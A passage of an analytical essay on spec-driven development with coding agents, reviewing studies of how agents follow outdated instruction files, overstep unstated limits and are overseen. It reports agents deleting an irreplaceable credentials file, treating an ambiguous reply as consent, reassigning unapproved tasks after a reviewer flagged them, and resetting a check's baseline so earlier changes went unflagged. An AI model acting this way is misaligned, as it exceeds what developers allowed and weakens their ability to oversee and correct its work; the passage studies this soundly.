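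The copier's sensors could detect very little, but Claude Code had read the code and described the mismatch accurately, so lack of access to the situation cannot explain why it followed the instruction file. Xu and Wu's explanation is that the file and the code reach the model with different authority. The harness inserts the file into a user message as instructions, which Claude Code says the agent must follow exactly, while the code arrives later as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions to prevent prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a web page or file takes over the agent. The same training gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code it once described.

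This would be an example of what Wittgenstein described, where training settles how a reader applies a rule. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The line in the instruction file was also a direct command about the choice at hand, while the code only showed what earlier programmers had done. An agent might prefer an explicit command wherever it found one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the outdated line in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool, or by pasting the existing code into the user's message.

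It is also unclear how far the agents misread their instructions. Xu and Wu deliberately put outdated files in the projects, but a file can also be ahead of the code. A team that has decided to move from print to logging may put the new rule in CLAUDE.md first and convert the old modules later. For that team, it would be good work to write the new feature to match the file and report the modules that don't yet comply, as Claude Code did. Even in the experiment, every Claude Code run passed its tests. Its choices made the code less consistent, which matters to the people who maintain it, but the tests did not measure consistency.

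Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend, because the request was for one new feature. The test failures may somewhat overstate the damage, since the original tests depended on the old conventions and would have needed updating even if someone had requested the conversion. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, an agent that notices a problem outside its task must record it and leave it alone.

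Claude Code's replies may not show how it made its choices. Suchman discussed DOCTOR, an early program that imitated a therapist, and the suggestion by its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, that the intelligence in its conversations came from its users. They treated its output as evidence of an intention behind it. Claude Code's replies are much better founded, since they name real files and real differences. But even if the final reply mentions a conflict, the agent may not have weighed the two sources before it wrote the code. It followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and fewer than half of those about configuration, which could mean that it took the consequences into account. That is only a guess, because these are just two exceptions among 16 kinds of choice.

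The instruction file largely determined which convention the agents used, but it left open how far to apply it, and this made a large difference. An instruction to use print for progress messages doesn't specify whether it covers old modules or only new code. Claude Code never extended such instructions to old modules, while Codex CLI sometimes did. Codex CLI's 20 rewrites came from 12 projects, each run twice. It rewrote old code both times in eight projects and only once in the other four. In those four, the same model with the same instruction file, code and request applied the instruction differently in the two runs.

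### Whether one more sentence solves the problem

In these projects, the extra sentence stopped the rewrites, and every test passed. A user has to add it only once. Xu and Wu suggest that agent developers put the same rule in their system prompts so that every user has it.

A defender of the control view can argue that this answers the critique. The instructions lacked a rule for conflicts with the code, and adding one largely eliminated the failure. On this view, Garfinkel's et cetera is a list of omissions that developers can work through, and the important ones may be few.

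But the sentence is itself a rule with an et cetera. It refers to the "conventions" of the existing code, and someone has to decide what counts as one. Suppose the photo app's instruction file requires that only the uploader may delete a photo, but the code lets any member delete it. Following the code would preserve a security fault. A sensible reader would call this a bug, not a convention, but the sentence includes no test for telling them apart. It is also little help with a project halfway through a conversion, where some modules use print and others use logging.

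Spec-driven development makes the difficulty worse, because a specification is supposed to disagree with the existing code. When the developer raises the photo limit in the specification from 10 megabytes to 20, the code has to change to match. If the agent counts the specification as documentation, it could take the extra sentence as an instruction to keep the old limit. Most agents would probably avoid such a crude mistake, but they would do it by working out what the sentence was for.

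Xu and Wu did not test these cases. In all 40 projects the file was outdated and the code was consistent, so following the sentence was always right. The next experiment could use the same projects but make the file newer than the code, with a note in the project history announcing the change. An agent that follows the purpose of the sentence should then follow the file. If 90 percent of choices still followed the code, the sentence would have replaced one blind rule with another, and putting it in every system prompt would harm teams whose files are newer than their code.

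Xu and Wu propose a better long-term remedy: training models to check the parts of an instruction file that describe the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule for the agent, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description that the agent can compare with the code. But people write descriptions as commands. "Use print() for progress messages" could be a rule or a description, and telling which takes the kind of judgement that Zimmerman's receptionists exercised.

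The instruction still worked, even though the agents had to interpret it. It was short and general and named none of the 16 kinds of choice, and the agents found the relevant conventions by reading the code. This fits the resource view rather well, since the agents got the details from the situation. The control view describes the rest of their behavior, because without the instruction they would have followed the file.

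### When nobody states the limits

Agents sometimes go wrong because of what the developer left unsaid. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on statements of scope that Abdo and Brom cite. In one scenario, a developer casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, named .env.old, is the only copy of the credentials for the live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files when given a short version of the request.

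Most developers told to "tidy up" would assume, without being told, that they should keep anything the company can't replace. Qu and colleagues tested how much it helps to put such limits in writing. In 76 pairs of scenarios, removing the statement of scope raised the share of runs that overstepped from zero to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7.

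The written limits clearly affected what the agents did, as the control view predicts. But Qu and colleagues argue that GLM-4.6's perfect record with the statement in place doesn't show that it could have found the limits by itself, because an agent given written limits only has to match its actions to the text. The receptionist who suspended the assignment rule, by contrast, had no list of permitted exceptions to consult.

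The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. Qu and colleagues selected these 76 by hand and describe the result as an upper bound for sensitive cases. When they also randomly varied other features, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A statement of scope may therefore matter a great deal for the request to tidy up a folder with credentials in it and very little for most other work, but the developer doesn't always know whether a folder contains credentials.

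The harness made a larger difference than the model. Across 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code with permission checks switched off, and in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, although the figures exclude runs that timed out. Asking lets the agent learn what the developer left unsaid before it acts, as long as it does not treat an ambiguous reply as consent.

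### "Should" and "must"

Some developers try to leave the agent less to interpret by wording their instructions more carefully. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and task files of 114 open-source projects against an international standard for software requirements. They derived 40 recommended practices from the best examples and discussed them with 15 practitioners.

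One practitioner explained that an agent may read "should" as permission to "go through the other way", so the team writes "you must do this, you must do that". Fourteen of the 15 practitioners agreed with the practice of using such words consistently. This advice comes from experience, and nobody tested the two wordings on the same tasks. An agent that treats "should" as optional may not be misreading it, because technical standards conventionally use "should" for recommendations that can be set aside for good reason, and models have presumably learned from many such documents.

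"Must" shows how binding an instruction is, but it does not help the agent decide what the instruction covers. "The app must make photo search fast" is as vague as it would be with "should". The researchers give a better example from a network monitoring project, which required results within 5 seconds for networks of up to 500 devices. The agent can test this requirement and knows when it applies, but it would still have to decide for itself what to do for a network of 800 devices.

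If nobody settles a question that the instructions leave open, the agent will probably settle it. One practitioner said the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another described a team that specified only its database. The agents modelled the rest of the program as a direct copy of the database because they had no other reference. A human programmer might have asked whether the team intended this.

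A third practitioner thought many of the practices unnecessary because "now the AI figures this out". The project data can't settle that disagreement. In projects with the best specifications, bug fixes made up a median of 11.8 percent of commits, compared with 20.4 percent in those with the worst. But the number of bugs per line of code differed little between the two groups, and the better-specified projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the others. Larger teams may write better specifications and also fix fewer bugs for other reasons. Claudino and colleagues treat these associations as hypotheses to test.

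Because a specification will be incomplete, they also recommend that its author mark undecided points with "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" to show the agent where it needs an answer from someone. Nine of the 15 practitioners strongly agreed with this practice. However, it can only help with gaps the author has noticed, and an outdated line in an instruction file usually survives because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

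## Whether specifications are revised as the work teaches

Many gaps in a specification become apparent only when somebody builds from it. The developer in the photo project decided that the app should shrink every picture to 1,024 pixels. Once people use the app, she may find that they also upload screenshots, whose text is unreadable at that size. She can change the specification and have the agent update the code, change only the code, or write a new specification for screenshots. Her usual choice would show whether she still directs the work through the specification.

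### Whether agents have brought back the waterfall

In the waterfall model, a team writes down all the requirements, then a complete design, and only then the code. François Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*, accuses spec-driven development of reviving this model. His main objection is that large upfront designs accumulate guesses. The design depends on the requirements and the task list depends on the design, so a wrong guess in the requirements can spread through all the documents before anyone runs any code. In one of his examples, a developer wanted a time-tracking app to display the current date, and Spec Kit produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text. He also describes an agent that marked the task of verifying its work as done after writing instructions for manual testing and no unit tests.

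Zaninotto prefers to work without a specification. He built a 3D sculpting tool with Claude Code in about ten hours by asking for one small feature at a time and correcting the program whenever the agent misunderstood him or his own idea worked badly. Some requests led to dead ends, which took up little time because the agent builds so quickly. His account is a good description of learning by building, but unlike someone building a payroll system, he could judge the result by looking at it and didn't need anyone else to agree on what it should do.

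Böckeler came to a similar view in her trials of Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl's framework. She thinks developers stay in control by taking small steps, and she is sceptical of long specifications written up front. In one trial, Spec Kit wrote notes on the classes in the existing code, and the agent later treated these notes as new requirements and wrote the classes again. She often writes some kind of specification first herself, so her doubts are about how much to write and how much to settle before any code exists.

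In April 2026, Marc Brooker called the comparison a misconception in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon makes Kiro, so he has an interest in the answer, though he writes that his opinions are his own. He concedes most of what the critics say. Hardly any project starts with all its requirements known, specifications are always incomplete, and a team probably shouldn't write the whole specification first. But in his account, people keep revising the specification, and the agent derives the code from each new version. The developer with the unreadable screenshots would change the sentence about resizing, and the agent would write new code to match.

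Like Suchman, Brooker compares the written text to a map, but he values the map because it lets the agent travel alone. He reports the largest gains in teams whose agents work for long periods without a person in the loop. This is somewhat at odds with his reply to the critics, because the longer an agent works alone, the more of the discoveries come when nobody is there to revise the specification. Either the agent revises its own document, as OpenAI instructs it to in PLANS.md, or the lesson goes only into the code until somebody notices.

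An article published by O'Reilly recommends shrinking the specification once the code and its tests exist. The team should delete the design text that repeats them and keep what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety constraints and what the product is not meant to do. A team that keeps everything ends up with two specifications, and agents will often try to obey both. The experiment by Xu and Wu suggests the problem may be worse, since their agents mostly obeyed the outdated text.

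All these writers expect people to learn something from building that the first version of the specification did not contain. They disagree about where to record it, and they argue mainly from their own experience.

### What practitioners do

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, looked at a much wider range of projects. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a spec-driven tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also assembled SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Almost all of the files date from 2025 or later.

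Because a corpus like that includes homework, copied templates and abandoned experiments, the researchers limited their main analysis to 266 repositories with a known tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars from other users, and at least ten commits that touched specifications. These repositories hold 36,890 specification files. One tool, OpenSpec, accounts for 78.4 percent of them, so many of the results reflect OpenSpec's way of filing documents as much as developers' habits.

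In the interviews, people's intentions kept developing while they built. One participant said that "the more you create, the better you'll become at knowing what you want". Agents drafted nearly all the specifications, and when they read the draft, some participants discovered what they had not yet decided. They refined the text over several rounds. Some who had only a vague idea built a prototype before specifying anything.

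Participants stopped refining their specifications at different points. Agarwal and colleagues list seven, all of whom had built spec-driven tools, who kept changing the specification throughout implementation or discarded it when they learned from the work what they needed. Five others, only one of them a tool maker, settled the text before implementation began. The remaining nine, all tool users, are in neither list. Twenty-one volunteers can't establish how common a practice is, but Brooker's account of a specification that people revise as they build matches what the tool makers do much better than what the users reported.

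Three participants followed a nearly waterfall process, specifying the whole system before writing code, sometimes over months. Two of them were still among the seven who kept changing the specification during implementation.

None of the interviewees recommended a single large specification, and the repositories show few signs of one. Excluding OpenSpec's records of individual changes, the median repository had 19 specifications, with a median length of 673 words. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both start a new specification for every change. Agarwal and colleagues think this explains why there are many short specifications, although a system with many features would produce much the same pattern.

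If they are right, the waterfall charge is not literally true, because these projects do not try to describe everything first. Zaninotto could answer that each change is a small waterfall, in which requirements, design, tasks and code still follow a fixed order. That is true of the tools' official workflow, but a waterfall that covers one change accumulates far fewer untested guesses than one that covers a whole product. Brooker's description does not fit well either, because people in such projects respond to what they have learned by writing the next document more often than by improving the last one.

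### Detail that goes out of date

A specification needs more revision if it contains things that change often. The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to keep implementation detail out of the specification, and most of the tool makers in the interviews tried to keep it out. Most users put it in, some because they did not trust the agent with a difficult part and others because the agent could not have known about an internal system or a team's conventions.

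Agarwal and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 documents from the 266 repositories to find out how common this is. They estimate that 77.6 percent of specifications contain implementation detail and that 58.2 percent have at least a section of it. The model had to support each label with a quotation, and 98.3 percent of the quotations appeared in the documents. This makes invented evidence unlikely, but the model may still have misjudged the passages it quoted.

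About three quarters of the specifications that include implementation detail name particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. Suppose the photo specification contains the sentence "PhotoResizer shrinks each photo to 1,024 pixels". If a developer renames PhotoResizer, the sentence becomes false even though the app behaves as before. The researchers conclude that such specifications go out of date sooner, a drawback that no participant mentioned.

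Implementation detail, which goes out of date, is also more common in the specifications that have to be maintained. OpenSpec keeps a long-lived document for each part of the system, called a capability spec, and a separate short specification for each change, which nobody has to maintain after the change is finished. 75 percent of capability specs have at least a section of implementation detail, compared with 40 percent of the archived changes.

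### Implementation drift and spec decay

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a specification and its code can diverge. Implementation drift occurs when the agent departs from the specification while building, and spec decay occurs when the code changes later but the specification isn't updated.

Suppose the photo specification gives a limit of 10 megabytes and the app accepts 20. If the agent originally wrote 20, that is implementation drift, and the code is probably wrong. If the agent wrote 10 and a developer raised the limit after users complained, that is spec decay, and the specification is wrong. The specification and the code look the same in both cases. Some practitioners look for such mismatches with scheduled reviews by agents or tests that exercise the whole program, but a person has to decide whether to change the specification or the code.

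Fourteen of the 21 participants said that specifications and code had diverged. Eight described implementation drift, and seven of them used other people's tools or general-purpose agents. One said that the agent "just goes off the rails" and does things nobody asked for. Seven participants, a more even mix of makers and users, described spec decay. One maker said that "the code part will be mutated, and the spec will be left alone".

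Specifications decay partly because a small change may affect ten other features, each with its own specification, and the developer may not know which ones to update. Many people also skip the specification process for small changes and bug fixes. One participant said there was no time for it when the live system needed an urgent repair. An estimated 82.0 percent of specifications describe new features, and only 16.5 percent describe fixes. Much of what developers learn from users probably reaches the code without being recorded in a specification.

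The tools do little to catch this afterwards. OpenSpec has a command that compares the code with the change just made, but Agarwal and colleagues could not determine whether any tool compares the two again months later. Participants who wanted such a check built their own. One tool maker found that a verification command, run on request, worked about half the time.

Reports of implementation drift probably make agents' departures from the specification seem more harmful than they are, because people complain about the departures they dislike. If an agent raises the photo limit because the sample photos are 12 megabytes, and the developer agrees, she is unlikely to describe this to an interviewer as drift. The interviews therefore show that harmful departures happen and that people recognise them, but not what share of all departures are harmful.

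Spec decay is harder to explain away on the control view, because a specification that nobody has updated since the code changed no longer determines what the code does. On the resource view, an outdated specification is unsurprising, because people stop maintaining a document once they have got what they needed from it.

### What the commit counts leave out

The number of commits that touch a specification should indicate how often people revise it. In the 266 repositories, 81.5 percent of specification files have only one recorded commit. Taken at face value, this means people write most specifications once and never change them.

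The figure understates revision, mainly because of how OpenSpec files its documents. If the developer uses OpenSpec to raise the photo limit from 10 megabytes to 20, the work might go like this:

1. The agent writes a specification for the change in a folder for open changes, and the developer commits it.
2. While building, they discover that large photos time out on slow connections. They add a requirement about this and commit the file again.
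3. When the change is complete, OpenSpec merges the new requirements into the capability spec for photo uploads.
4. OpenSpec moves the specification for the change to an archive folder, and the developer commits the move.

Agarwal and colleagues retrieved file histories without tracking files to new locations. The archived specification therefore has one recorded commit, the move, and the revision in step 2 is missing. Archived changes make up slightly more than half of the sample (19,067 files), and 95.4 percent of them have a single commit. Excluding them lowers the share with a single commit from 81.5 to about 67 percent.

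Commit histories omit some revisions. Developers often squash a series of commits into one before adding their work to the main version, so its history doesn't include the intermediate versions. An agent and a developer can also rewrite a draft ten times in conversation before they commit anything. The specification for the large TypeScript refactoring went through 14 rounds of refinement and then stayed fixed, so a count of revisions made after coding started would be zero.

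A second commit to a specification does not prove that anyone learned anything, because it may only correct a typo. Of the files from a tool called MoAI-ADK, 60.3 percent have three or more commits, a far higher share than in the rest of the sample. But MoAI-ADK updates a specification's status after implementation, which may account for some of those commits, and most of the MoAI-ADK files come from the tool maker's own repository.

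More than half of OpenSpec's capability specs have at least two commits, and 30.2 percent have three or more, so people do keep many of them up to date. But the update happens in step 3, after the agent has written the code. The agent works from the specification for the change, and the capability spec then records the result.

Even with these corrections, about two thirds of the remaining files show no recorded edit, although the repositories were selected for frequent commits to their specifications. Frequent commits do not guarantee much revision, because ten commits can add ten new files. Still, specifications that people repeatedly rewrite over months seem uncommon in public projects.

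### Documents that describe the work as if it had been planned

A well-maintained specification can also hide how much changed. In 1986, the year before Suchman's book, David Parnas and Paul Clements published *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Parnas and Clements argued that documentation should stay current, present a system as if its designers had proceeded rationally, and record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

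Suchman observed that descriptions written after the event make action look more planned than it was. Parnas and Clements recommended writing such descriptions on purpose. The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a document. Someone maintaining the photo app needs to know that screenshots keep their full size and photos do not, but she doesn't need to read about the weeks when nobody had thought of screenshots. Someone who wants to know whether the plan controlled the work does need that history, and a document that leaves it out will mislead them.

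OpenSpec preserves both kinds of information to some extent. Its capability specs resemble the idealised account that Parnas and Clements wanted, and its archive is closer to what happened. But in most archived records, an agent describes what changed without explaining why. No participant described a tool that records rejected designs. If the developer tried a larger size for all photos before making an exception for screenshots, the archive may not record that, and a later agent may propose the same failed idea.

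Another problem with keeping the archive among the project's working files is that an agent searching them for the photo limit can find every limit that was ever in force. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving agents the current specification and leaving the older records for people to consult.

### Students who had to write the specification first

Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a university course in which eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to commit a dated specification for each part before its code, and each commit had to name the specification it implemented. These rules make the order of specification and code easier to see than in an ordinary repository.

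The students delivered 277 specifications and edited 12 percent of them after implementation started. The 277 include some that no commit named, so the researchers could not tell when implementation of those started. Among specifications named in at least one commit, the share was about 17 percent. One pair revised half of its 14 specifications, while six pairs revised none.

The assignment partly explains the low figure. Students who changed direction were supposed to write a new file and state which old one it replaced, so a student who followed the instructions would have left the original unchanged. But only one of the 277 specifications is marked as replacing another, so either the students rarely changed direction or they did so without recording it. The specifications also had little time to go out of date in a single week.

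The students recorded which specification each commit implemented, but these records were little help in determining what effect the specifications had. One pair, who built an app called DeliveryFast, had three specifications. All three were implemented in commits, none was revised afterwards, and every commit that added code was linked to a specification. By these measures, the project is one of the course's strongest cases for the control view. But 136,991 of its 137,733 lines were a script and its output, which consisted of thousands of nearly identical functions that the application never used. One of the students had asked the agent how to reach 100,000 lines, and the agent had suggested generating them.

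Another pair faked its process, but not in the way Parnas and Clements recommended. The day the assignment was due, a student asked the agent for specifications dated from the start of the project. The pair then replaced its commit history, which had contained no specifications, with one in which 22 commits added them. Three of those commits were dated before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues found this out because GitHub keeps a separate activity log that the pair could not rewrite.

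More often, students neglected their specifications. One pair committed 13 files that contained a title and a promise to add details later, and never filled them in. Agents committed 69 percent of the specifications across the course, sometimes after a prompt of a few words. One student recalled that the tests kept passing while the app still didn't meet some of the specified requirements. Few people would revise a specification they had barely written and perhaps not read closely, whatever they learned from the work.

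### Plans that almost nobody edits

The plan that an agent writes for one task is closer to a task file than to a specification. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, can draft such a plan as a Markdown file, which the developer can edit or approve before the agent starts. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 repositories for these files in the folders that Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini would be expected to use. They found 85 plans in ten repositories.

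Of the 85 plans, 78 had a single commit and seven had been revised. The researchers conclude that most are temporary task records that nobody intended to maintain. This is plausible because the plans mostly contain implementation steps, the files to change, and ways to test the result. One, for example, describes how to move a project's automated tests from one service to another, and it needs no updating once the tests have moved.

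The sample is too narrow to support many conclusions about plans in general. A single repository supplied 66 of the plans, and one developer contributed 64 of those. The search also missed every plan that stayed on a developer's own computer, probably the great majority. Abubakar and colleagues point out that the repository data cannot show whether an agent used a plan during implementation or somebody committed it by accident.

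### What an unedited specification can mean

The three studies found fairly similar, low rates of revision. In public repositories, 18.5 percent of specifications had more than one recorded commit. Students edited 12 percent of theirs after starting the code, and developers revised 8 percent of the agent plans. But all three figures count only changes to files already committed, so they miss drafts rewritten before the first commit and lessons recorded in the code or in a new file. Because the studies share this limitation, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

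Taken literally, the figures count against the resource view, which predicts that people will often rewrite a specification as they learn from the work. A defender can reply that people do learn but put the lessons somewhere other than the specification, and the interviews support this. But that reply is compatible with almost any rate of editing. Testing it requires finding out what happened around each unedited file.

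Suppose the photo specification has one commit and the app is finished. The table lists some ways this could have happened.

| What happened | What the repository contains | What to look for in the session logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent built from the text and found nothing to change. | Text and code agree. | The agent opens the specification when it needs a decision, and the code follows. |
| People revised the text before committing it. | Text and code agree. | Edits to the draft, and the failures or questions that prompted them. |
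| The agent barely used the text but made similar choices. | Text and code mostly agree. | The agent never opens the specification, or works from later messages. |
| The developer stopped using the text and changed the code directly. | Text and code disagree. | A request for the change that does not mention the specification. |
| A new specification replaced the old one. | A later file covers the same behaviour. | Which of the two files the agent opens. |

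When the specification and the code disagree, the repository's history can sometimes show why. If the first version of the upload code already accepted 20 megabytes, the agent departed from the specification, but if the limit was raised three months later, the specification went out of date. To tell which happened, someone has to compare what the specification required with what the code did at each date, because a count of commits doesn't show this.

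SpecMine would allow a crude version of this check on a large scale. It includes 435,401 references from OpenSpec task files to code files, and records whether the task was ticked off and whether the code file existed at that point. A ticked-off task naming a nonexistent file would be a good place to look for a departure from the plan, although the agent may simply have chosen a better file name.

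A specification that agrees with the code is much harder to interpret. The agent may have followed it, somebody may have revised it to fit the code, or the agent may have made the same choices without it. Researchers can distinguish these cases only from the session logs, which record when the agent opened the file and what people told it in the meantime. Pinto and colleagues came closest to having this data because the assignment required students to save every session. But only 48 percent of the agents' commits fell within two hours of a recorded session, and the team used the sessions mainly to study prompts and trace the invented code.

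Several people interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that writing a specification, or reading the agent's draft of one, had made their own intentions clearer. Even complete logs would not show this benefit. While writing the specification, the developer of the photo app might decide who can delete a photo, and from then on give the agent better instructions, whether or not it ever reads the file. The researchers propose comparing developers who give their specification to the agent, developers who write one and withhold it, and developers who write none. If the agents did as well when developers withheld the specification, it would have helped by preparing the developer, much as Suchman's canoeist prepares by studying the rapids from the bank.

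## Who corrects the mismatch between document and situation

A specification and a finished app may agree only because somebody kept correcting one or the other. In the photo project, the record might show twelve tasks ticked off and an app that does everything the specification requires. But during the run, the developer may have told the agent to leave a folder alone, undone one of its changes and restarted it twice. Someone who sees only the finished files will attribute the result to the specification and miss her corrections.

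This work usually leaves traces in four places:

- the messages people sent after the agent had started
- edits to the specification or the task file during the run
- commits that belong to no task
- stops, restarts and approvals in the execution log

For each correction, one has to find out what was wrong, who noticed it and who fixed it. The name on an approval is not enough to establish this. Abdo and Brom cite Adam Manji's study of a startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

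### Nine features and 247 checks

Abdo and Brom's own workflow leaves unusually full traces. The user and Claude Code write a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan and a task file, in that order. The user must approve each document in words before work on the next begins. A coordinating agent then gives each task to a fresh agent, which receives only that task and a list of the files it may change.

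After each block of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the path, size and modification time of every file in the output folder with those at the start of the round. It is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no completed task declared.

In September and October 2026, Abdo and Brom used this workflow for nine features in seven projects. Four were software, such as a numerical solver in Fortran. The other five produced books, a research dossier and their research paper about the workflow. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. Of the 293 unfinished tasks, 291 belong to two book revisions, one interrupted and the other still under way, so the total doesn't mean the agents failed at half their work.

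The coordinating agent flagged 11 of its 247 checks, and the table sorts them by what had changed the files.

| What changed the files | Flagged checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage | 6 | The check stopped three rounds. Two others stopped because a task had failed its own test. In one, the agent deleted the files without asking, then paused for the authors. |
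| The coordinating agent, at the authors' request or with their permission | 3 | Work continued each time, once after the agent had logged a stop. |
| A test command that rebuilt files its task had not listed | 1 | Work continued. |
| An agent that ran a syntax check on its own initiative | 1 | The check stopped the round, and the authors approved deleting the leftover files. |

Most of the stops were over trivial things, such as a temporary file or a changed modification time. After the sync program stopped work on their paper, the authors told the coordinating agent to carry on without asking at each step. That was reasonable, but it also meant nobody would look closely at the next alarm.

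The 11 flagged checks don't include every undeclared change. Abdo and Brom read all the entries and found others in checks that the agent had recorded as clean. In one project, for example, the agent had rerun parts of a data pipeline outside any task. At least three times, it also took a new inventory as its baseline, so earlier changes no longer counted as differences.

Abdo and Brom trace the problems to three sources. They made requests in the middle of a round, the environment changed files, and the coordinating agent decided for itself when its rules applied. Only the last is a failure to follow the document in the ordinary sense. The workflow's rules had not provided for the other two, so somebody had to decide what to do about them.

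### An unclear answer taken as consent

In the clearest example, the coordinating agent asked the authors whether to keep the original figures in a chapter of a technical book or replace them with openly licensed ones. They asked it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a task file the authors had already approved.

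A reviewing agent then inspected the new tasks and reported that nobody had approved them and that one left a decision to the agent that would carry out the task. Within two minutes, the coordinating agent had edited the tasks and assigned them without asking the authors or requesting another review. The authors objected after the replacement and ordered the agent to reverse it.

The inventory check flagged the reversal but not the replacement, presumably because the four added tasks listed the files they would change. The check could detect that a file had changed but not whether anybody wanted the change, which is much the same limitation the copier's sensors had.

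Once the original figures were restored, comparing the chapter with the approved documents would reveal no error. A reader would need the messages and the file history to learn that the agent had misunderstood the authors and that they had corrected it.

The agent asked before acting, which is what developers usually want. But the answer needed as much interpretation as any line in a specification, and the agent settled on one reading when a second question would have taken the authors a few seconds to answer. People who rely on questions to fill gaps in a document should expect some of the answers to be incomplete.

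### Corrections that the workflow had no rule for

The workflow has no rule for changing the task file during a round. In some features the coordinating agents improvised one, writing numbered amendments that the authors approved. One would expect this improvisation from Suchman's account of plans. It is also consistent with the control view, as long as the amendment comes before the work it describes. But the authors also made requests directly, and the resulting changes had no corresponding task.

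The authors also broke their own rule that the text of one book would change only through tasks, which they had written into its specification. They committed changes and edited chapters online while rounds were running, once while a task was writing to the same chapter. The check missed one of these edits because a running task had already declared that chapter. Since the authors had written the rule themselves, they presumably knew what it required and thought the edits were worth making anyway.

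Recorded problems were not always fixed. In four tasks of one round, the agent noted that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures, and left the figures alone as instructed. Each time, the coordinating agent copied the note into its list of findings, but nobody acted on it until the authors read the chapter.

These cases are good evidence of what corrections look like but weak evidence of how common they are. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and then studied their own behaviour. Claude Code classified the causes from logs it had written itself, and no second person checked the classification. There was also no control condition, such as the same tasks without the inventory checks or the lists of permitted files, so we can't tell whether Abdo and Brom would have had more to correct without these measures.

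### Corrections in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of developers in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent genuine.

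Only 1,504 episodes (9.33 percent) showed a visible resolution in the conversation. In 1,376 of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 83, and the agent corrected itself in 45.

This result follows partly from the definition, which counts a problem as an episode only if the developer reacts to it. If an agent runs its tests, finds a bug and fixes it before anybody comments, the bug doesn't appear in the data. The 45 cases therefore don't show how often agents correct themselves. The data also omit repairs that developers make by silently editing the code, because the conversation doesn't record them. The figures do show that developers regularly have to tell agents that something is wrong.

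Agents corrected themselves more often when the computer reported the error. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved episodes involving malformed commands, wrong paths and similar mistakes. (The paper gives this as a fifth of all such episodes, resolved or not, but that would be about 94, and the whole dataset has only 45 self-corrections.) A command with a wrong path usually produces an error message, but code based on a wrong guess about what the developer wants may run without errors, as when one agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling.

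In 90.5 percent of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Tang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the agents are safe, because the developers may have intervened before a mistake could spread. The logs don't show how much damage uncorrected agents would have done. The language model's judgements of severity also matched the experts' in only 64 percent of a sample.

Some corrections seem not to carry over to the next session. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without any. The correction may have stayed in the conversation and never reached a file that the next session would read. Some projects may also be harder for agents, which would produce the same pattern.

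These data also affect how to read the earlier finding that departures from a plan did not predict later corrections to the code. About 5,800 of the sessions come from SWE-chat, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. They counted only later edits to the code as corrections. If a developer objects during a session and the agent fixes the code, she may have no reason to edit it afterwards, and the session would then count as needing no correction. Researchers could match the two datasets session by session to find out whether agents that depart further from their plans also receive more objections.

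### How developers oversee agents

Conversation logs leave out what developers do before a session and what they skip afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it works, and reviewing the result.

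Developers do much of the correcting before the agent starts. One called the instruction file the most important asset and described "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating" it. Others refined the agent's plan over several rounds of review, or wrote the central code themselves when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. The log of a clean run afterwards will not include this work.

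The developers gave the agent small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to check afterwards, and few of them watched it work. When an agent went off course, one developer found that redirecting it did not help and instead stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

The developers discussed reviewing more than any other kind of oversight, and they had found ways to do less of it. Several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said "I just look at the plan", and another wanted tasks that a model "can blindly follow". Agents abandon many of their planned steps, so a developer who checks the plan but not the code can approve work that the agent never did.

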